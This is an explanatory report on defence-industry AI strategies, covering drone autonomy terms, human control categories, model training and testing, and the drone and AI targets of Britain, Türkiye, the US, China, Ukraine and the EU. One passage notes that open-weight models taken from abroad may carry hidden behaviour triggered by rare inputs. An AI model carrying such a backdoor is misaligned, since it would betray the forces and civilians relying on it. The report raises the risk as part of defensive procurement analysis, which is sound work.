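# Military AI in national defence-industry strategies: autonomous uncrewed aircraft, shared models and common AI platforms

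## What is a defence-industry AI strategy, and what terms does it use?

A defence-industry AI strategy is a government's plan for having its own firms, universities and agencies build artificial intelligence for the armed forces. Governments pay for research, announce what they plan to buy, and in some countries set up shared stores of data and software for many firms to use. Uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), commonly called drones, feature prominently in these plans. They are aircraft with no one on board, flown remotely by a person, by software, or by both. A strategy may be spread across several documents. British ministers have divided theirs among an industrial strategy, an AI strategy, a drone strategy and an internal rulebook, so reading only one gives a misleading picture of what the country has decided.

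### Three kinds of document

A defence-industry strategy sets out what a country's firms should be able to make. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025) lists "frontier industries" that ministers want to grow, including drones and autonomous systems, AI, space and quantum technologies. It then describes how the government will support industry, through research money, technical colleges, help with exports and a five-year forecast of purchases. Its natural reader is a company director deciding whether to open a production line.

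A military AI strategy is about how the armed forces will adopt AI. Most of the opening of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) concerns the ministry's own staff, data and habits, and which tools are mature enough to roll out now. In one of its examples, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade on an exercise in Estonia in May 2021 tried a program that shortened their planning by processing data on terrain and surroundings. It matters little for that purpose which country's firm wrote the program.

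A weapons policy sets out what the armed forces may use, and how. The best-known example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that requires designers to let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive provides no funding and excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a reconnaissance aircraft that flies itself from take-off to landing. By contrast, the UK Ministry of Defence's internal rulebook, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI across the whole ministry, including object-recognition software for reconnaissance.

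Real documents mix the three. The 2022 AI strategy has a long part on supporting British AI suppliers, which is industrial policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Drone Strategy* deals with purchasing rules, supply chains, technical standards and test sites in about ten pages. In the United States, Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president had told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House memorandum on the subject also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so a single order touched both adoption and weapons rules. (News coverage since then shows no new text, and the definitions further down are those of 2023.)

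The practical solution is to classify individual sentences rather than whole documents. A government that promises domestic firms will build swarming drones has not committed anyone to using them without supervision. Nor does banning some use of a weapon settle who will manufacture it.

### Who does what

One British purchase involved most of the actors. In March 2024 the Royal Air Force published its plan for "autonomous collaborative platforms", uncrewed aircraft that support or accompany crewed ones, using the Defence Drone Strategy as its baseline. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced that the first such aircraft, StormShroud Mk1, was in service. Two months later the ministry's procurement agency, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), published *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025), a public notice to alert firms to a further upcoming purchase.

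The ministry decides what the forces need and how much to spend. Under the 2025 industrial strategy, a new Military Strategic Headquarters sets out the military problem, and a National Armaments Director works with industry to find possible solutions. The procurement agency turns the need into contracts. In Türkiye, one body, the SSB, both buys equipment and develops the industry, which gives it more influence over firms than an office that only buys would have. The Pentagon has been reorganising its procurement. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

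Large contractors, known as primes, build complex aircraft and make other companies' parts work together. Start-ups and other small firms tend to supply software and cheap airframes, and to work quickly. Both supplied the drones that Britain bought for Ukraine. The ministry's Defence Drone Strategy reports that developers there made hundreds of hardware and software changes, often within days and sometimes within hours. Universities contribute research and graduates.

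AI laboratories, the newest participants, supply general-purpose models that contractors can adapt, and they may attach conditions. In February 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Aviation regulators are also involved, since firms need their permission to test aircraft in national airspace.

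### Automation and autonomy

An automated system follows preset rules, while an autonomous one chooses how to reach a goal. Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, written for the Royal Australian Air Force, describes automation as a rule (if condition X holds, do Y) and argues that most systems flying today are highly automated rather than autonomous. The MQ-9A Reaper, for years the backbone of Western drone fleets, is instead remotely controlled by a pilot who makes the decisions over a satellite link.

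In JSP 936 the ministry adds that the overall activity of an autonomous system may be predictable while its individual actions are not. Engineers can in principle read a script and know what the aircraft will do in each case the script covers. If a system works out its own course of action, they have to test it in many situations and judge from the results.

The key terms have no settled definitions. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, warned in *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) that people sometimes use them interchangeably. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described autonomy as a capability that lets a *particular action* of a system be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". Bornstein (2015) passed this influential definition on to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. The definition is too loose because it includes automatic actions,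 but its focus on a particular action is useful. In this report, autonomy means a system's ability to carry out a given function without human input while it does so, and it has to be judged separately for each function.

### One reconnaissance flight

Suppose an unarmed aircraft is sent to photograph a bridge. The operator gives it the destination and an area to avoid. Halfway there, it loses satellite positioning, so its software estimates the aircraft's position from the ground below and its motion sensors. The software then detects cloud across the planned route, compares two alternatives and chooses one. This aircraft is autonomous in navigation because its software does all this without anyone on the ground steering.

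People control everything else about the flight remotely. A second person turns and zooms the camera and picks the pictures worth keeping. An analyst decides whether the shape on the bridge is a lorry, and the operator decides when to leave.

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link may turn round and fly home by a stored procedure. This is automation, even though the aircraft appears to act independently. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, does not count an automatic return after a lost link as autonomous operation.

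Giving the whole aircraft a single "level of autonomy" hides which of its functions are automated. Suppose a pilot steers a second aircraft by hand while its software picks out vehicles and marks them as targets. Averaging over functions might give both aircraft the same middling grade, though the first can at worst get lost and the second can mark a civilian vehicle as a target. The scale in Joyce's article has a similar problem. Its top level, Level 5, is a machine that determines its flight path, targets and attacks with no human intervention. The bridge-photographing aircraft determines its own flight path but has no weapon, so it doesn't fit sensibly anywhere on the scale.

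The Defense Science Board long ago recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy", and the Australian Army's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Strategy V2.0* comes with a caution against calling a platform autonomous when the system around it is not. NATO's definition of autonomy still includes levels. JSP 936 also keeps the phrase but requires staff to assess the impact of each mode and each level separately, which is a fair compromise. A buyer can learn more from a level attached to a named function, such as navigating without help in daylight, than from one attached to a whole aircraft, which is closer to advertising.

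### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human *in the loop* needs a person to approve each action. A system with a human *on the loop* acts without waiting for permission, but a person supervises it and can step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories for weapons, which depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

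| Everyday phrase | Pentagon category | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets; the weapon engages only those |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Watches, and can halt an engagement that the system has begun |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon | Activates the system, which then selects and engages targets without further input |

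The match is rough. A missile that guides itself to a target an operator chose counts as semi-autonomous, although nobody approves its last few seconds of flight. "Human in the loop" is also not the Pentagon's standard. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase was not in the department's policy, and the 2023 definitions don't use it either.

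The same aircraft can have a human on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. Joyce describes several new combat aircraft, including the Australian Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kızılelma, as "human-on-the-loop" because a mission commander supervises while they fly and sense. Joyce adds that they cannot yet make lethal decisions on their own. Under the American table, an aircraft that cannot fire until a person has picked the target has a human *in* the loop for that function.

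The same drone could also fit different labels, depending on its settings and its owner's orders. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones with an "operator on the loop", as Just Security recounts, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to engage. The later discussion of human control covers what the law and military policy require of that choice.

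### Swarms, models and shared platforms

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that one person directs the group rather than each vehicle. Drones flown in formation by separate pilots are not a swarm.

In this field, a model is software whose behaviour came from data. A programmer writing rules by hand to recognise lorries would have to describe a lorry from every angle, whereas a learning program finds the patterns itself from examples. The examples, often labelled by people, are the training data. The program stores what it learns as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets others download the weights and run them on their own computers. This matters to a defence ministry because the model keeps working on a closed network and the developer cannot switch it off remotely, though the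 licence may still set conditions.

A model library is a shared store of trained models, each with a record of what went into it and its terms of use. A sector-wide AI platform is a broader shared service where firms, universities and agencies can prepare data, then train, test and run models, so that a ten-person company does not have to buy its own computing centre. Türkiye's EVREN is the main example in later sections.

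### From video to the aircraft's computer

Suppose an air force wants software that finds vehicles in the video from its reconnaissance drones. In outline, the work goes like this.

1. Collect. Aircraft record video over many places and in different seasons, and crews note the height, the weather and the camera. The armed forces usually hold this material, which is why firms ask for access to it.
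2. Label. People go through selected frames, draw a box round each vehicle and write down what it is. Others check a share of their work. The team locks away part of the collection for later testing.
3. Train. The program guesses what is in a frame, compares its guess with the label and adjusts its weights slightly, over and over. Many teams start from an open-weight model that has already learned from ordinary photographs, and so need fewer military ones.
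4. Test. The team runs the model on the footage it locked away and then on trial flights, counting the vehicles it misses and the vehicles it imagines. The counts mean little unless the team breaks them down by conditions such as light, season and height.
5. Install. Engineers shrink the model until it fits the small computer on the aircraft, check that shrinking has not spoiled it, and connect it to the camera and the operator's screen.
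6. Monitor and update. Crews report mistakes, new video goes back to step 1, and a corrected model has to pass step 4 again before it flies.

Engineers call the tools and routines used to run this cycle MLOps, short for machine-learning operations. A shared data pool lets firms share the results of steps 1 and 2. A shared library provides finished models from steps 3 and 4, ideally with their test records, and a shared platform provides the infrastructure for most of the cycle.

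Step 4 matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a model that learned from summer footage may do badly over snow. Specialists call this difference between the conditions in training and those in use distribution shift. In JSP 936 the ministry accepts that AI cannot be expected to work reliably outside the operating context it was designed for, and that nobody can guarantee freedom from error even within that context. A test result therefore applies only to the conditions of the test. A second firm that takes the model from a library and puts it on a different aircraft, with a different camera at a different height, has to repeat at least steps 4 and 5.

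The aircraft then has a program that draws boxes round vehicles. A box can turn the camera, cue a weapon or prompt an analyst to look more closely, depending on what the designers connect the program to and what its users allow.

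## What goals have governments set for autonomy, swarms and AI?

Governments publish many numbers about their defence industries, but few concern autonomy. They often publish budgets and export earnings, and the United States and Ukraine have counted drones in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Governments rarely set goals for what an aircraft should be able to do on its own or how many aircraft one person should direct. It therefore matters whether a goal measures money, aircraft or research projects, or only sets a deadline.

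### Türkiye

The Turkish presidency published its annual programme for 2027 in October 2026, and the state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, summarised the defence goals in *Savunma sanayisinde yerlilik artacak, küresel rekabet gücü yükselecek*. The government will continue eight research projects that use AI as a "horizontal" technology, meaning one that serves many kinds of equipment, and start two more. It will also continue three projects on autonomous systems. The summary gives no names, budgets or end dates for any of these projects. It lists no goals for UAV autonomy, swarms or shared models, and does not mention EVREN, the shared AI platform.

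The list of AI research projects is not growing quickly. Daily Sabah reported that nine research projects using AI were to continue under the 2026 programme, so the total would rise from nine to ten if both new projects start and officials count the same way in both years. *Türk Savunma Sanayisinin 2027 Hedefleri* (Şencan, 2026) lists 2025 results beside 2027 targets, but it shows only a dash for autonomous systems in 2025, so there is no starting figure to compare with that target.

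The programme also promises support for research in "deep and breakthrough" technologies, including AI and autonomous systems. The aviation news site haber.aero reported almost the same wording in the programme for 2025. Officials copy the sentence each year from the country's development plan for 2024–2028, which SSB's *2026 Yılı Performans Programı* (2026) quotes.

The government's most important numerical targets are industrial. By the end of 2027, it wants to raise domestic content in defence products from 82.3% in 2025 to 84%, exports from $10.1 billion to $11.5 billion, and turnover from $25 billion to $28 billion. It also wants employment to reach about 138,000, though officials give the 2025 figure only as "over 100,000".

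SSB's performance programme, in which the agency commits itself to measurable results, has only two indicators, turnover and exports. In January 2026 SSB set that year's export target at $8 billion, about a fifth below the $10.1 billion that Turkish firms had already exported in 2025. The turnover target of $22.5 billion was also below the 2025 result. The export target was lower than the 2025 result because SSB was working from an estimate of only $7.3 billion for 2025 exports, but it is still an undemanding target.

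The 2027 targets are more ambitious, since they exceed even the estimates for 2028 that SSB published in January. The export target still implies a slowdown, from growth of about 41% between 2024 and 2025 to 14% over the following two years. The employment target may be harder to meet.

It is difficult to find out how much of the money goes to AI. SSB expected to spend about 1.4 billion lira from its ordinary budget on developing the industry in 2026, while the projects it manages are worth more than $100 billion, including those still out to tender. Much of the buying goes through a separate Defence Industry Support Fund, which the law keeps outside the general budget. Defence24's *Türkiye raises defence spending by 229%* reported that rise as a cumulative three-year target for defence as a whole, to be reached in 2029. If the rise is in lira, inflation will account for some of it. The same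 economic programme forecasts inflation of 28.4% at the end of 2026 and 16% in 2027.

### United Kingdom

British figures are far more detailed. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published in June, spending on "AI and autonomy" rises from £380 million in the financial year 2026/27 to £700 million, then £1.2 billion, and finally £1.3 billion in 2029/30. That makes about £3.6 billion over four years, or a little over 1% of the £298 billion the ministry plans to spend on everything. (The contractor Thales dates the £380 million to "next year" in Thales' *The harness, not the model*. It belongs to the financial year that began in April 2026.)

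Some of this more than threefold budget increase may reflect how spending is labelled. The plan has a separate row for "uncrewed systems", which falls from £330 million to £160 million over the same period, and an autonomous drone could plausibly be counted in either row. Together, the two rows roughly double, from £710 million to £1.46 billion.

The ministry also aims to spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technologies. The plan reports 12% for 2026/27 and 16% for 2029/30, so on these figures the ministry meets the target from the start. But the largest category in the first year is "other", which accounts for £910 million of the £2.1 billion counted as novel technology. Without it, the share drops to just under 7%. "Other" may well contain novel technologies, perhaps including quantum technology, which the target names but the plan doesn't list separately, but readers can't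 confirm this from the plan.

Ministers have promised "over £5bn" for autonomous systems over four years, which they call their largest ever investment in drones. The priced items in the plan's list add up to about £4.8 billion, and more than half of that is for use at sea: £1.3 billion for a fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels, £1.1 billion for mine hunting and £230 million for work on the seabed. Projects that are clearly about aircraft, or drones launched from them, get about £1.3 billion.

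The aircraft goals are the most concrete part.

- Project CORVUS: up to 24 surveillance drones by 2029, to replace the Army's Watchkeeper.
- Project NYX: up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030, to fly alongside Apache helicopters, for £220 million.
- Collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters: £300 million to start a British programme, with a demonstrator flying "by at least 2030".
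- Project VANQUISH: trials of jet-powered drones that would work with the F-35B fighters on the Navy's carriers.

For VANQUISH, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A Talon Blue will demonstrate autonomous operations aboard a Queen Elizabeth-class carrier in trials now planned for 2027, according to Chapman (2026), in *Royal Navy to fly Northrop's Talon Blue CCA from carrier in 2027*. The aircraft is American, which is relevant to the next section's discussion of domestic production.

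Swarms get much less funding. A new unit called Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which reports directly to the head of the armed forces, has £100 million over four years to work in sprints of six to nine months on four areas: swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, planning, intelligence analysis, and making sense of radio signals where an enemy is jamming them. If the four share the money equally, swarms will receive about £25 million. The Ministry of Defence's *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit* (2026) reports that the ministry spent that much on one order in November, for hundreds of drones and some electronic warfare equipment. A further £50 million goes to payloads that aircraft can launch in flight, with swarms of small drones as one example. Neither budget includes a number of aircraft or a date for a working swarm.

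The plan has no target for a shared model library either. The closest thing is a £310 million Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon, which is supposed to set common standards, data frameworks and assurance methods for the whole field. Assurance means the evidence and argument that a system is fit and safe for a stated use. The plan names AI investments worth £300 million over four years: the taskforce, a decision-support software programme called FRONTIER, and two smaller projects for land commanders and underwater surveillance. The rest of the £3.6 billion must be inside larger programmes, and the ministry does not break it down.

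The Ministry of Defence's goals for its own working habits are looser still. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter of 10 June to all staff from the defence secretary and the department's most senior officials, promises "specific, measurable lines of effort" and lists some two dozen actions. Only one, for staff to take up existing AI training within a year, has a time limit. Others begin "aim to" or "look to". The actions most relevant to shared models are to connect defence data at every level of secrecy in a network and to work with the AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task" quickly. A fuller strategy with action plans is due to follow, but the letter gives no date for it.

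It is unclear whether these goals will survive changes of minister. John Healey, who signed the letter, resigned as defence secretary. His successor, Dan Jarvis, signed the foreword to the plan, but within months of its publication Wes Streeting had replaced him and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The campaign group Drone Wars UK recounts these changes in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's web page now labels the plan a publication of the Starmer government.

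Browning (2026), in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m drone commitment*, reported that the Budget of 28 October keeps £5 billion for uncrewed systems over the rest of the parliament. It also announces £400 million for Army drones and a new ministry-led unit to make testing them easier. The June plan already had a £400 million line for cheap, expendable systems for soldiers, commandos and special forces. The two sums may be the same money, so adding them together could count it twice.

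Britain also aims to buy software and AI faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the ministry has put these purchases through a three-month process since April 2026, and that contracts above £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the old average covers large contracts of every kind, including those for warships and vehicles.

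### United States

American goals put more emphasis on quantity. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth told the services to give every squad small, expendable drones by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. The main programme for buying them is the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which set out to spend about $1 billion in four rounds. The first round was to buy 30,000 drones from up to a dozen firms and the last 150,000 from about five, with the price per drone falling by around half. Officials spoke of hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027. Under an earlier scheme, Replicator, the Pentagon had promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025.

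All of these targets are for the number of aircraft. Giving a squad a cheap drone satisfies Hegseth's order whether a soldier steers it by hand or it can navigate home on its own.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 deals with software and centres on seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with AI. The strategy also sets an unusually specific deadline for getting the newest commercial AI models to military users, within 30 days of their public release. The section on testing discusses whether that is enough time to test a model properly. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, in its first budget request with a separate section on the subject, but Congress decides how much it receives.

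### China

Chinese officials write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. They see it as the stage after mechanised warfare, built on engines and armour, and "informatised" warfare, built on networks. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said it was approaching. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party's leadership called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and of the means to counter those of an opponent.

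The Chinese Communist Party has set deadlines for the armed forces as a whole. They are to meet a set of goals by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, largely complete their modernisation by 2035 and be "world-class" by the middle of the century. These public texts give no figures for drones, swarms or spending on military AI. The government announces a single total for defence each March, with little detail. A one-party state has less need to publish a target in order to pursue it, so this vagueness does not imply a lack of ambition.

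### Ukraine and the European Union

Ukraine sets yearly numerical targets for drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a target of one million for 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, in 2025. Ministers also want more of these aircraft to keep working when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and they have paid firms to develop the software. There is no public numerical target for this, and a country at war has an obvious reason not to disclose what share of its drones can fly through jamming.

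The European Union has no air force, so it aims to get member states to buy and build together. In its defence roadmap of October 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, largely a network for detecting and stopping hostile drones. It should have an initial capacity by the end of 2026 and be fully working by the end of 2027. The Commission also wants member states to make at least 40% of their defence purchases jointly by the end of 2027. A separate fund offers €150 billion in loans for defence equipment, including drones, AI and artillery shells, but reserves no fixed share for drones or AI.

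### The goals side by side

| | Money | Quantities | Research and projects | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | No AI total in the reported 2027 goals; exports of $11.5bn, turnover of $28bn | 84% domestic content; no count of UAVs or swarms | 8 projects using AI continue and 2 start; 3 on autonomous systems continue | 2027 |
| United Kingdom | AI and autonomy: £380m in 2026/27, rising to £1.3bn in 2029/30 | Up to 24 surveillance drones and up to 24 armed drones | £100m for four areas of AI work, swarms among them | Carrier trial 2027; drones 2029 and 2030; uncrewed jet demonstrator 2030 |
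| United States | $13.4bn requested for autonomy, fiscal 2026 | Drones for every squad; 30,000 in the first buying round | Seven AI projects, one on swarms | Squads by September 2026; hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027 |
| China | One total for all defence | None in the public texts | Faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces | 2027, 2035 and mid-century, for the armed forces as a whole |
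| Ukraine | No separate public figure for autonomy | About 4.5 million first-person-view drones planned for 2025 | Support for software that copes with jamming | Yearly |
| European Union | €150bn in loans for defence of all kinds | 40% of purchases made jointly | Drone Defence Initiative | End of 2026 and end of 2027 |

The amounts in the money column are not directly comparable, so using them to rank the six by ambition would be meaningless. The British figure covers four years and the American figure covers one. The European figure is lending that governments have to repay, and the Turkish figures are what firms earn.

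### Which goals could an outsider check?

An outsider can check a goal if it names something countable and a deadline, and if someone then publishes the count. Britain's planned trial of an uncrewed jet on a Queen Elizabeth-class ship in 2027 is easy to check because the outcome will be clear and many people will be watching. The demonstrator due by 2030 is nearly as easy to check, as is the European target of 40% for joint purchases, provided the Commission defines "joint" in advance.

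Some goals look precise but are worded too loosely to hold a government to. "Up to 24" drones sets only a maximum, so the ministry would meet that goal even if the Army received six by 2029. "At least 12" would have committed it to a minimum. The British promise to make the Army "ten times more lethal" cannot be measured, because the plan does not define a unit of lethality or give the starting value. The 2025 defence review, quoted in the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, advises the forces to take on autonomous systems "in high numbers" within five years, but does not say how many that means.

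Some goals are easy to check but uninformative. Türkiye's goal of continuing ten AI projects, for example, is met as long as nobody cancels them, and because the public account does not name the projects, an outsider cannot see what became of them. The export target is better, though SSB compiles the figure itself. The turnover figure relies on what firms report to the agency, mostly through an online system called YETEN. Domestic content is harder still to check, because the figure depends on how officials treat an imported engine or chip inside a Turkish product. In early 2028 a journalist can confirm that the government has announced 84%, but would need the method and data behind the figure to confirm that it is correct.

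The UK Ministry of Defence has undertaken to report to Parliament every year on progress and on changes to its spending plans, with the first report due by July 2027. Readers will be able to check whether AI and autonomy received the planned £380 million in 2026/27, and are on course for £700 million the year after, only if the ministry publishes the same table of novel technologies with the same categories. One reason for concern is that the ministry ended its 2025 industrial strategy with an accountability table, then announced in the 2026 plan that it would be "reviewing and rescoping" the investment behind that strategy's commitments. The plan is also careless with some figures. It gives the cost of the same carrier aircraft project as "almost £250m" on one page and "almost £240m" on another, and the size of a Canadian training area as 2,700 square kilometres in one passage and 2,700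 square metres in a later one.

The vaguest goals are ones that no government could fail to meet. They include China's call to speed up the development of unmanned forces, Türkiye's yearly promise to "support" AI research, and several actions in the British letter, such as making the most advanced AI models available "as soon as possible".

Governments have two good reasons to keep some goals vague. The first is that technology changes so quickly that a government that fixed its 2033 purchases today would probably buy the wrong thing. British ministers give this reason for leaving part of the money after 2030 unallocated. The second is secrecy. The plan omits some capabilities, and the ministry briefs the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, about them privately. These reasons justify withholding some details, but they don't explain why the ministry could not say how many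 aircraft one operator should be able to direct in an unclassified swarm trial.

The larger gap is that none of the goals in the table covers how well anything should work. Governments have promised sums of money, numbers of drones and dates for first flights, but a ministry could deliver all of these with aircraft that get lost whenever satellite navigation drops out. Thales similarly urges the British ministry to measure AI investment "by mission effect rather than experiment volume". Thales has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells the surrounding systems that it says produce the effect, but the advice is sound. A checkable goal for autonomy might be that by 2029 a reconnaissance aircraft will complete an unfamiliar route without satellite navigation in at least nine of ten trials, in summer and in winter, and that the ministry will publish the failures. Such a goal would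 reveal very little to an enemy, and Parliament would learn more from it than from the £1.3 billion figure.

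## Why do governments want these technologies made at home?

Türkiye's target of 84% domestic content quantifies an aim that many defence ministries share. They call it sovereign capability, meaning a capability that a state can use, change and sustain without permission from another state or a foreign firm. Governments give several reasons for wanting it, some much stronger than others.

### Embargoes

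Türkiye's allies have repeatedly cut off or restricted its arms supplies. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo from 1975 to 1978, after Türkiye intervened in Cyprus, and Germany restricted exports in 1992. After Türkiye bought S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia, the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme and, in late 2020, sanctioned the SSB. In 2024 the German research institute SWP described these measures as triggers for Türkiye's turn to domestic production.

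A foreign government can also gain a say over a drone by controlling exports of a single part. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera turret used on the Bayraktar TB2, the best-known Turkish drone, while Azerbaijan was using the aircraft against Armenian forces. The manufacturer, Baykar, replaced it with a turret from the Turkish firm Aselsan.

Governments do not always announce an embargo. Güvenç (2026), in *Can Turkey's defense industry deliver strategic autonomy for Ankara?*, describes how Germany held back submarine equipment without announcing it during a dispute over the eastern Mediterranean, and later released it.

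Britain has no recent history of this kind, and its ministers worry more about quantity. They concluded from the war in Ukraine that armed forces can fight only for as long as industry can resupply them. In a war involving several allies, each government would probably supply its own forces first. The United States gave Europeans another reason for concern in March 2025, when it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week.

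### Software, secrecy and jobs

The most persuasive reason for making autonomous aircraft at home is control over their software. In 2006 Lord Drayson, then Britain's procurement minister, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the technology it needed to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. He obtained assurances later that year. Such control is more pressing for drones, which developers in Ukraine have had to alter within days or even hours. If a foreign firm holds the source code, each change has to wait for that firm's engineers and possibly for an export licence.

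Developing these technologies at home helps governments keep training data secret. A collection of reconnaissance video can reveal more than the images themselves, including where aircraft flew, how well their cameras work and which vehicles the analysts were looking for. A ministry that sends the video abroad for labelling or training has to trust the foreign firm's staff and the laws they work under.

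Ministers often argue that making these technologies at home helps the economy. Britain's 2025 industrial strategy, subtitled "Making Defence an Engine for Growth", proposed an offset policy that would require foreign winners of large contracts to invest in Britain. Turkish defence employment rose from 35,502 in 2016 to 81,132 at the end of 2022, according to SWP, and exports reached $5.5 billion in 2023, about a third of them from Baykar. These figures measure the industry's growth, but not what its engineers would have produced elsewhere. If a home-made drone costs more than an equally good import, the difference is a subsidy, and ministers should justify it on that basis.

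Exports and independence support each other, since fewer foreign governments can veto the sale of an aircraft with fewer foreign parts. That freedom can worry other countries. SWP notes that Türkiye is willing to sell to opposing sides of the same conflict.

### The case for buying abroad or building with allies

The main objection to making these technologies at home is that a small domestic market makes each aircraft more expensive. Suppose the software for an autonomous drone costs £120 million to develop. That adds £5 million to the cost of each aircraft if Britain buys 24, the most it plans to buy under Project CORVUS, but £500,000 if the cost is spread over 240. If ten allies each develop their own version for 24 aircraft, together they pay for the same work ten times, and each learns from a tenth of the flight experience they could have shared.

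Home production can also be slow. Britain's Watchkeeper drone was a domestic adaptation of the Israeli Hermes 450. The Army ordered it in 2005 for service in 2010 but did not declare it fully operational until 2018. Meanwhile, British forces leased the Israeli original and flew it in Afghanistan. Britain faces a similar choice over uncrewed jets today. An American aircraft is due to fly from a British carrier in 2027, while the British demonstrator is due by 2030.

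Türkiye has run into these limits too. Güvenç calls the link between strategic autonomy and the country's industrial capabilities "more rhetorical than real", because Turkish firms still need foreign engines and missile seekers. Ankara recently decided to buy 20 Eurofighters because its own fighter, the KAAN, will not be available before 2030 even on an optimistic schedule. Güvenç adds that the industry gained much of its know-how through joint ventures and coproduction, so cutting ties with partners could slow it down.

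Building with allies spreads the cost but gives each partner a veto over exports. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain make the Eurofighter together. In early 2024, Britain and Spain had approved its sale to Türkiye, but Germany and Italy had not.

Complete self-sufficiency is therefore unrealistic for a country the size of Britain or Türkiye. Domestic production makes most sense for cheap drones and their software, where development costs are modest and being able to change them overnight is worth paying for. It makes much less sense for a jet if the country will buy only two dozen.

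### Five layers of dependence

An AI system has at least five layers, which different organisations may control, though politicians often call the whole system sovereign. Being cut off from some layers would also cause harm sooner than being cut off from others.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and governments that license exports | Installed chips keep working; replacement and expansion stall |
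| Computing centres | The state, a domestic firm or a foreign cloud company | A state-run centre carries on; a rented service can end at once |
| Base models | Developers, the leading ones American or Chinese | Access to a hosted model ends; a downloaded one keeps working but ages |
| Data | Usually the armed forces | Little changes if the ministry holds its own copies |
| Integration | A large contractor or software firm | The system runs, but few others know how to change it |

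Chips are the hardest layer to produce domestically. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. No medium-sized country can reproduce that supply chain. SWP lists semiconductors among the imports that Turkish arms makers need. A ministry can at least buy spare chips in advance, which it cannot do with a service rented by the hour.

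A computing centre inside the country may still depend on a foreign company. In September 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a secure cloud cut off from the internet, which Google presented as sovereign. The design keeps British data in Britain and should prevent anyone from switching the service off remotely, but the ministry still relies on an American company for software updates.

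Open-weight models offer a way to avoid depending on the developer of a base model, the general model that engineers adapt to particular tasks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by task. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

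A lag of three or even six months hardly matters to ministries that take years to buy equipment, and software that spots lorries from a drone doesn't need the most capable language model. The model's origin matters more. A NATO country that wants the best open weights has to take them from China and check them for hidden behaviour that a rare input might trigger, which testing can't fully rule out. If it chooses the American model instead, it accepts a longer lag and depends on Amazon continuing to release weights. Either way, it can keep the model it has downloaded but may not be able to make the next one.

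A national platform such as Türkiye's EVREN can keep all military video in the country and still depend on foreign chips and open-weight models. This partial independence is worthwhile, provided ministers describe it accurately. Data and integration are the cheapest layers for a state to control. A ministry can replace a model when it has to if it has its own data and test sets, and engineers who understand how the parts connect.

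### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

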